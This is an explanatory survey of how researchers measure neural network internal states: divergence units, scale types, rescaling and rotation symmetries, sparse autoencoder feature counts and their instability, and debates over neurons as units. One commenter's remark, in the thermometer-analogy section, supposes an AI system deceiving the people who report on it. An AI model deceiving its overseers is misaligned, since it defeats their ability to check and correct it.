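# Measuring the internal states of neural networks: proposed quantities, their units and how they are tested

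## What there is to measure, and why it has no natural unit

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly correcting them on data. When the network processes an input, it uses the input and the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, the last of which determine the output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights and activations what a trained network is doing.

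A measure of a network's internal state is a rule that turns weights or activations into a number or another short summary. Researchers have proposed many. Some count the features a network uses, where a feature is a property of the input or of the network's state that a fixed combination of activations represents. Others measure how strongly a concept is present, how much one part of the network contributes to the output, how much processing goes into each word, how much reasoning could happen without appearing in the text, or how complex a solution the network has learned. A more recent group gives its results in words. None of these measures is as well established as temperature is in physics, where people agree on what a reading means and what follows from it.

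In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that an experimenter can record every weight, every activation and every step of training. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, because the parts are simple and visible but their interaction is nonlinear and involves enormous numbers of variables. They propose looking for coarse aggregate quantities that obey laws, as pressure and volume do in a gas, but this leaves open which quantities to look for.

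### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, which has fewer than a thousand entries in the smallest models and many thousands in large ones. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current list and adds it to that list, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting list and the updates from all the layers so far.

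A layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier token, then uses those weights to mix information from the stream at those tokens and bring it to the current one. Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by an incoming weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. In the simplest case this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the activation by a set of outgoing weights and adds the products to the stream. Neurons, heads and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that an experimenter can change separately.

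After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into the transformer's output, a probability distribution over the next token. To write text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

Many experiments change something inside the model and compare the output distribution before and after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an original distribution P and an altered one Q, it is

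D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Suppose that a model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, and that after some change to the model each has 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat; with logarithms to base 2 the same divergence comes out as 0.53 bits. It has a concrete meaning in coding theory, as the average extra length of message that someone pays for encoding tokens drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also lopsided: with P and Q exchanged, the example gives 0.51 nats, so a researcher who publishes a divergence has to state which distribution came first.

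The divergence depends only on the outputs, so two networks that compute the same function give the same value, however differently their weights are arranged. Unlike activations, it has a unit that comes from probability theory and doesn't depend on the network designer's choices.

### The thermometer argument

The online essay *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* discusses what an interpretability tool would need in order to deserve comparison with a thermometer. It begins with a proposal its author often hears, in which researchers examine parts of a network, write down what each part seems to do, and train a second network on these explanations so that it can produce new ones. The equivalent in physics would have been to have people touch many things and report how hot they felt, then train a network to imitate the reports, which would not have produced a thermometer.

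The author gives two reasons why a thermometer is valuable. Its output is a single number, which different people understand in the same way and know how to handle mathematically. That number also predicts that when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm, more or less whatever they are made of. On this view, most of the value lies in the discovery that one number per object is enough for the prediction, and the instrument comes after that discovery. An equivalent for networks would be a tool that gives a simple output for part of a network, from which someone could predict other facts about the network almost without exception and across many settings. The author writes that "we do not get to choose the ontology", and a convention adopted because it is convenient to compute would lack most of this value.

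Several commenters doubted the analogy. One objected that people can measure weight and temperature coherently because they understand laws about them, and asked what alignment (roughly, an AI system's acting as people intend) could be a function of, and whether that would be all of human values. The author answered that the thing to measure need not be alignment. Another commenter, arguing from psychology, distinguished an object's temperature from its perceived temperature, which is a relation between a person and the object. Fingers are probably a good instrument for measuring perceived temperature. On this view, if alignment is more like a psychological trait than a physical quantity, human reports may have the best construct validity of any available measure, meaning that they may best capture what the measure is named after. They would predict behaviour reliably, though far from deterministically.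 A further commenter replied that nobody knows quite what human reports measure, so it is hard to say how well they would work in unfamiliar cases, such as when a system deceives the people doing the reporting.

The psychological objection has more force when a question borrows its terms from human experience, as "How hard is the model thinking?" does, than when it is a physical sort of question, such as how far the output moves when someone switches off an attention head. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a class of concepts, including poverty, that Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt regard as too many-sided for any single metric. Such concepts need several indices, chosen to suit the purpose. Some of what people would like to know about language models may well be of this kind, in which case no amount of ingenuity will produce a single measure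 of it.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn, who work on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, raise a different worry, that measurement can come too early. They hold that a young science first has to find out which hypotheses deserve consideration. Biologists, for example, discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. A single number is useful for deciding between two well-understood theories, because researchers can choose one for which the theories predict different values. It is little help to someone who has not yet thought of the right theory, such as a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy without knowing about nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn say interpretability researchers have yet to settle whether "feature" is even the right basic concept.

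Olah and Jermyn add that summary numbers hide detail. The standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four data sets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that declare that a metric corresponds to some property of interest and then measure it with great care, when the declaration was the doubtful step. In their own work, they got promising summary statistics while testing a variant of the sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary). They discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves.

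In the meantime, they recommend looking for structure too intricate to have come from the instrument, such as the detail in Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. They concede that this approach can mislead. Certain methods for highlighting the pixels that matter to an image classifier produce striking pictures whose structure comes mostly from the original image and reveals little about the network.

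Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disputes their premise. He argues that the field has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience along with the idea that networks "represent" things and the practice of damaging a part to see what fails. But he calls the question partly subjective, thinks the inherited paradigm has served neuroscience rather poorly, and describes the field's recent phase as a crisis. Adam Shai, replying to him, guessed that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mostly mean that it lacks a good paradigm. If he is right, the two sides disagree about little, and the warning about premature numbers still applies.

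It does not follow that measurement should wait for theory. Thermometry did not.

### Checking the first thermometers

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang told that story in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes set out its central difficulty. An investigator wants to know a quantity X, temperature, which nobody can observe directly, and infers it from something visible, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference requires a law connecting X and Y. But testing that law requires knowing the values of X and Y together, and nobody can yet measure X.

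This was a practical problem, because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Makers marked each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which liquid was best by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions and comparing the readings with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. At a calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury was closest. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat raises water by one degree anywhere on the scale. John Dalton, among others, rejected this assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

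In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing any true temperature. He reasoned that a type of thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least agree with other thermometers of its own type. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and mercury in another read 354. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340. The test rules out many candidates, but passing it does not prove that an instrument is right, since two types could each pass and still contradict one another.

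Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. It started from bodily sensation, then moved to thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers, and then to numbered thermometers. Each stage relied on the one before and corrected it. NYU's notes on the opening chapter of *Inventing Temperature* give the example of lukewarm water, which feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold; a thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. Even the fixed points needed correction. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then boiled at 112 degrees under ordinary pressure. The circularity is real, but people overcame it by repeatedly improving the concept and the instruments together.

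Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, applies Regnault's test to instruments produced by machine learning. Two thermometers calibrated by models trained on data could each pass the usual checks of predictive accuracy and still differ from one another by an amount that varies with the temperature. In physics this counts as a failure of measurement, not as noise. She calls a learned measurement stable when every legitimate way of carrying out the learning, such as a fresh training run, gives equivalent readings of the same observations. She shows that good generalisation, calibration and robustness do not guarantee stability. Many of the tools for measuring networks are themselves trained networks or classifiers, so the condition applies to them directly.

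"Equivalent" needs a definition, though. Readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit differ at nearly every temperature and no one minds.

### What kind of number a reading is

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Stevens, a psychologist, was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had not agreed after seven years on whether human sensation can be measured.

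An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other increasing series of numbers would work as well. Saying that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9 is therefore meaningless. Strictly speaking, so is averaging the numbers, although Stevens allowed that psychologists who do this often get useful results. A thermoscope also gives an ordinal scale.

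On an interval scale, equal differences between readings represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so something at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as something at 30. The readings on such a scale can all be multiplied by a positive constant and have another constant added, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, mass or temperature in kelvin, has a true zero. Its readings can only be multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres, so something twice as long in one unit is twice as long in any other. Counts can't be rescaled at all, because a dozen eggs is twelve in any system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Stevens in calling such scales absolute.

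This classification is useful for quantities measured in networks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a true zero, and converting it from nats to bits only multiplies it by a constant, so "twice the divergence" is meaningful. A score for the presence of a concept is on an interval scale at best, because its zero depends on which neutral texts the researcher used for comparison. A count of features would be on an absolute scale if there were a settled way to tell one feature from two. The activation of a single neuron has a true zero and many decimal places, so it might be expected to rank well in this classification.

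### One function, many sets of numbers

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias can make its activation ten times larger without changing the function the network computes. For example, a neuron might have two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.3, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the total is 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the neuron passes on 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the total to 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, but the neuron still passes on 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. When the total is negative, both versions pass on zero, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers on every input.

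The factor of 10 could be any positive number, and each neuron can have its own. Rescaling preserves the ratios between a single neuron's activations, so if its activation on one token is double that on another, it stays double. But a suitable choice of factors can make either of two active neurons the larger, so neither ratios nor order are preserved between neurons. In Stevens's terms, each ReLU neuron has a ratio scale with its own unit. Anyone could therefore reverse a ranking of neurons by raw activation, or by how much their activations vary, without changing the model's behaviour.

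*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which proposes a way of pruning networks, corrects for this scaling by multiplying the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared length of its outgoing weights. When the activation grows by a factor s and the outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, the variance grows by s² and the squared length shrinks by s², so the product is unchanged. The product reflects what the neuron contributes to the next layer, regardless of how the scale is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights.

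The exact rescaling trick needs an activation function for which scaling the input scales the output equally. This holds for the ReLU and, as *Flat oceans* (2026) notes, for its variant the leaky ReLU. It fails for the smoother functions that many transformers use, but some of those transformers have an additional multiplying branch in each neuron that can be rescaled in the same way, so the problem remains. The weights can also change in ways that the textbook symmetries don't cover. For three small ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, *Flat oceans* reports between 3,221 and 3,824 independent directions per network in which a slight change of the weights leaves the outputs on 10,000 images unaffected. Rescaling accounts for 192 of them. Most of the others are a weaker kind of freedom, because they preserve the outputs on those images but not necessarily on every input.

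Sizes in the residual stream are also arbitrary where the model normalises the stream before using it. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) reports that multiplying a hidden state by factors from 0.01 to 100, with the weights fixed, left the loss unchanged to the reported precision in two trained architectures, GCT and nGPT. The loss is the error that training minimises. In models like these, the length of the hidden state at that point does not affect performance, so a measure based on it would depend on an arbitrary scale.

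Some published measures change when the weights are rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines a family of metrics meant to assess from the weights alone how well a network has been trained. The paper shows that multiplying the first weight matrix of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive number b and the second by 1/b leaves the function unchanged, but can push each metric based on the size of the weights above or below any chosen value, depending on b. The one exception is the exponent α, which describes the shape of a certain distribution computed from the weights and not its size. Its proponents hold that well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6.

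Mason-Williams and colleagues tested α differently. They trained 100 small networks to about 97 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, and every layer's average α fell in the recommended range. They then reset single layers to their values from before training. Some layers can be reset with hardly any loss of accuracy, yet α for those layers often landed far outside the range. Replacing a layer with random values often ruined a network while α stayed near 5. This test is looser than the algebraic rescaling test, because resetting such a layer leaves the network's behaviour almost, but not exactly, the same. It is still enough to show that a measure can pass the algebraic test, as any constant would, without tracking what it is named for.

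The second example concerns the residual stream as a whole. Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, which are (3, 4) for some token. A neuron with incoming weights (2, 1) computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we rotate the plane so that (3, 4) moves to (5, 0), and apply the same rotation to the neuron's weights, the weights become (2, −1). The neuron still computes 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10, although both numbers in the stream have changed and one is now zero.

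In a real transformer the rotation has to reach everything that touches the stream. Write x for the stream, A for the matrix through which a layer reads it, σ for the function inside the neurons and B for the matrix through which the layer writes its result, so that the layer adds Bσ(Ax). Let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ its reverse, with QᵀQ = 1. Replace x by Qx, A by AQᵀ and B by QB. The layer then adds

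QBσ(AQᵀQx) = QBσ(Ax),

which is the old contribution, rotated. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the two rotations cancel before the neurons apply σ, so it does not matter that σ itself would not tolerate rotation. The sum of stream and contribution comes out rotated as well, and the next layer can treat it in the same way. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that one and the same rotation must run through the initial lookup table, all the layers and the final output matrix.

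Transformers also normalise the stream between layers, and the method they use determines which rotations leave the model's output unchanged. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root-mean-square size. Rotation preserves that size, so any rotation is allowed once RMSNorm's adjustable scale factors have been moved into the neighbouring matrices. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the list, which singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal. Only rotations that keep this direction fixed are harmless, unless someone first rewrites the model in an equivalent RMSNorm form. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate language models, removing extreme values that would otherwise make it hard to fit their numbers into four bits each.

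Rotating a model's coordinate system can change a measurement even when the model's outputs stay the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated five small language models and checked that their outputs stayed the same to within numerical error. He then applied parallel analysis, which estimates how many independent patterns of variation in a table of data stand out from chance. Here the table has a row for each token of a passage and a column for each number in the stream. The procedure estimates what chance would produce by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any pattern that spans several columns. But the columns depend on the coordinate system. If the only pattern in the data lies within one column, shuffling doesn't change its strength, and the procedure counts zero patterns. If the data are rotated so that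 the same pattern spreads over three columns, the procedure counts one, given enough tokens.

In Karasan's typical comparison, rotation changed the count for 79 per cent of passages. The changes were small, with a median of 2 against counts of around 39. But the count fed into a yes-or-no judgement on whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and 26 per cent of those judgements flipped in the typical comparison. When he repeated the shuffles with new random numbers on the unrotated models, none of 1,200 judgements flipped. Karasan also built two alternative scores from lengths and inner products, which rotation preserves. These scores moved by less than one part in ten million and distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as the count did. The exact percentages depend on the rotations he chose, which tend to spread out concentrated values.

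The coordinates of a trained model may carry traces of how training went, and Karasan's requirement does not rule out readings that depend on them. A reading has to survive rotation only if it is presented as a property of the function that the model computes. A reading presented as a fact about one file of weights does not have to, but then it supports no conclusion about another file that behaves identically.

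### Six questions for any measure

A researcher who meets a new measure of a network's internal state can put six questions to it.

1. What exactly does it define? Another team should be able to apply the rule to the same network and know whether they have applied it correctly.
2. In what unit does it state its readings, and on what type of scale? The answer settles whether "more", "three more" or "three times more" means anything.
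3. Under which changes does the reading stay the same? Rescaling and rotation are the minimum wherever the architecture permits them. A second training run from a different random start is a harder test, because there the function changes a little too.
4. How noisy is it? Every measure has a noise floor, the distance its readings move when nothing of interest has changed, and differences smaller than that are not findings. It also helps to know what the measure returns for a network with random weights, in which there is nothing to find. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 untrained layers at random, and a small but noticeable share of them had an α in the range that supposedly marks good training.
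5. What behaviour does it predict? A thermometer reading tells its user which way heat will flow between objects the user has never tested. A measure that has only ever matched the data its inventor tuned it on has not reached that point.
6. Does changing it change behaviour? A quantity can predict an output because both depend on something else, as a falling barometer predicts rain. An intervention, in which the experimenter sets the quantity deliberately and watches the output, can tell the two cases apart, provided that it changes little else along the way.

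## Counting the features a model uses

Counts can't be rescaled, so they seem to avoid the problem of units. The simplest way to summarise a network's state would therefore be to list and count the features active at a given token.

Neurons would be the easiest things to count, but many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons.

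Superposition has been the usual explanation for how a network can represent more features than there are numbers in its internal state. A list of 768 numbers allows only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, a network can give each feature its own direction with only slight interference. Counting the features then requires finding those directions first.

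### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder. They choose one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, run a large body of text through the model and record the activations there as lists of numbers. They then train the autoencoder to rewrite each list, x, in three steps.

1. Encode. The autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score for every entry in a dictionary. The dictionary normally has many more entries than x has numbers.
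2. Keep a few. It sets most of the scores to zero. One version uses a ReLU for this. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest.
3. Rebuild. Each entry has its own direction, which is a list as long as x. The autoencoder multiplies the direction of each surviving entry by its score and adds up the results, plus a second bias.

In symbols, the scores are f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and the rebuilt list is x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, where σ is the function that removes most of the scores.

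Suppose x is (2, 1) and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, the scores are 2, 1 and 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Keeping only the largest score approximates x as 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.32² = 0.16 and the squared length of x is 5, so one active entry accounts for about 97 per cent of the squared length.

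Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S is a penalty that grows with the activity in f and λ sets the penalty's weight. The TopK version needs no penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the learned items "latents" because it is an open question whether each one corresponds to a feature the model uses. The word "entry" also leaves that question open.

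Researchers usually publish two figures for an autoencoder. One is L0, the number of entries active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The other is the loss recovered, the share of the model's performance that survives when the rebuilt activations replace the originals:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal).

L_normal is the model's ordinary loss, L_rebuilt is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0 nats, the loss recovered is 1 − (3.2 − 3.0)/(10.0 − 3.0), or 97 per cent. Wiping out a whole layer's stream makes the model perform very poorly, so a high percentage is easy to reach. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which is a stricter test.

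Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, all with the same penalty. Four are enough to show the pattern.

| Dictionary entries | Active per token (L0) | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

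As the dictionary grew 32-fold from 3,072 entries, the number of active entries per token stayed between 42 and 44. A different λ would have given a different number, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 uses about 43 features per token at this layer. In a TopK autoencoder, the number is k, which the researcher picks before training.

### What changes when the dictionary changes

Researchers could agree on a standard setting for λ or k, but deciding what counts as one feature is harder. In one case, a small dictionary had a single entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it leaves open whether the model has one base64 feature or three.

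Leask and colleagues tested whether small dictionaries miss features that larger ones find by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and recording the reconstruction error. The error falls if the new entry carries information the small dictionary lacked, and rises if the small dictionary already had that information, because the combined autoencoder then adds it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next smaller one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, which is a reason to train larger ones.

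The remaining entries of a larger dictionary mostly redescribe what the smaller one already covered, sometimes by combining its entries rather than splitting them. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries describes a blue square using two of them, one for blue and one for square. With nine entries, one for each combination, only one is needed. The penalty on activity favours the larger dictionary, which lowers the count of active entries from two to one although the network has not changed.

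To test whether real entries are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder to rebuild each direction in a 49,152-entry dictionary from a smaller dictionary of 2,304 entries. It used about four of the smaller dictionary's entries for each direction. An "Albert Einstein" direction, for example, was split into entries for science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so many entries may contain something that the combinations leave out. The experiments cover two small models. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and doubt that any size yields the true list.

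More data would not settle every case. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Two runs, two lists

Dictionaries of the same size can have different contents. An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 dictionary entries and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

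Dictionary entries have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair the entries from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoding or rebuilding direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their entries. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other, and the trend suggested that some would remain unique however many runs were added. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, two runs with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30 per cent.

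The unshared entries were less interpretable on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the entry it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another would find.

Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. Autoencoders that used a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the scores had more overlap than TopK ones, and earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent of entries in common. TopK autoencoders fall far short of Žliobaitė's condition that a learned instrument give equivalent readings after a fresh training run. Two runs with the same k have the same number of active entries because the researcher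 sets that number, but the entries themselves differ.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An entry that responds to a recognisable concept may not show that the concept is in the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In most cases, they set k to 32 and used a dictionary with 64 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions.

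For 100 entries from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what made the entry active. It then read new passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the entry. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised copies overlapped. For the smallest models, the randomised copies scored lower than the trained networks. A control in which each occurrence of a word got new random numbers scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

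Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language. Most words and topics are rare, so text is already sparse before a model processes it, and multiplying by random weights largely preserves that sparsity. Trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct words activated an entry. In random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers. The result means that a long list of interpretable features may describe the text more than the network, so a feature count would be more informative if reported with the count for a randomised copy of the network.

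### Better dictionaries, pieces of weights, or neurons after all

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists splitting and instability across seeds among the failures of sparse autoencoders, but newer training methods address both. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside large ones and train each to rebuild the activations using only its own entries. This makes the larger dictionary less likely to split general entries, or to leave gaps in them, as when a "starts with L" entry is inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Archetypal autoencoders, first developed for vision models, allow only directions that are weighted averages of real activations, which makes the dictionaries from separate runs more similar.

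A restriction can produce this kind of agreement whether or not the restriction is true of the model. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, another team had matched the entries of autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and found them well aligned. Every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the alignment.

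Parameter decomposition looks for components in a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter on any one input. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD, one such method, found fewer working pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. She takes this as one reason to think that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where interference would make too much noise. However, VPD would also produce a low count if it merged or missed pieces.

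In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early and misread the classic evidence for superposition. He helped find that evidence in 2019, in a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now points out that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts began by responding to one idea and broadened from there. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself".

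In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing". Splitting causes the same difficulty for dictionaries. Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work.

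*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides firmer evidence than earlier work. It examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program named John the Ripper, so it has two functions when classified by input but only one when classified by output.

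In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen blocks, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

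Neurons have an advantage over dictionary entries because two teams studying the same weights will find the same neurons. Fixing the allowed loss also gives the count a definition that others can apply. But neurons in Qwen models have an extra multiplying branch that lets anyone rescale an activation without changing the model's function, so a ranking by raw activation depends partly on a scale that training happened to set. The 320 neurons are enough, but a better ranking might give a smaller set. A neuron in a small model also may not do as much as a neuron in a large one, so the twentyfold rise does not mean that the larger model uses twenty times as many concepts.

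### From a count to a number of bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace the count with a length. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, which entries are active and how strongly. The friend rebuilds the activations from these. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Over a large body of text the dictionary makes up a negligible share of it, which leaves the cost per token. With L0 active entries out of D, and B bits for each strength, that cost is at most about

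L0 × (B + log₂ D).

This formula includes the information needed to specify the order of the entries. Their order doesn't affect the sum, so a better code can specify only which entries are in the set.

In an invented example, two dictionaries describe the same activations. The first has 16,384 entries, of which 50 are active on a typical token, and the second has 65,536, of which 30 are active. The number of bits needed to name the active entries is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of that size, which is about 490 for the first dictionary and 370 for the second. Recording the strength of each active entry at 8 bits adds 400 and 240 bits. The totals are about 890 and 610 bits, so the larger dictionary gives the shorter message even though each of its active entries takes more bits to name.

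The comparison is fair only if both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. If they don't, either the sender using the worse dictionary must add a correction, or both dictionaries must meet a common limit on the error. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the limit to apply either to the error in the activations or to the resulting rise in the model's loss. A limit on the loss is better for comparisons because rescaling the weights doesn't affect it.

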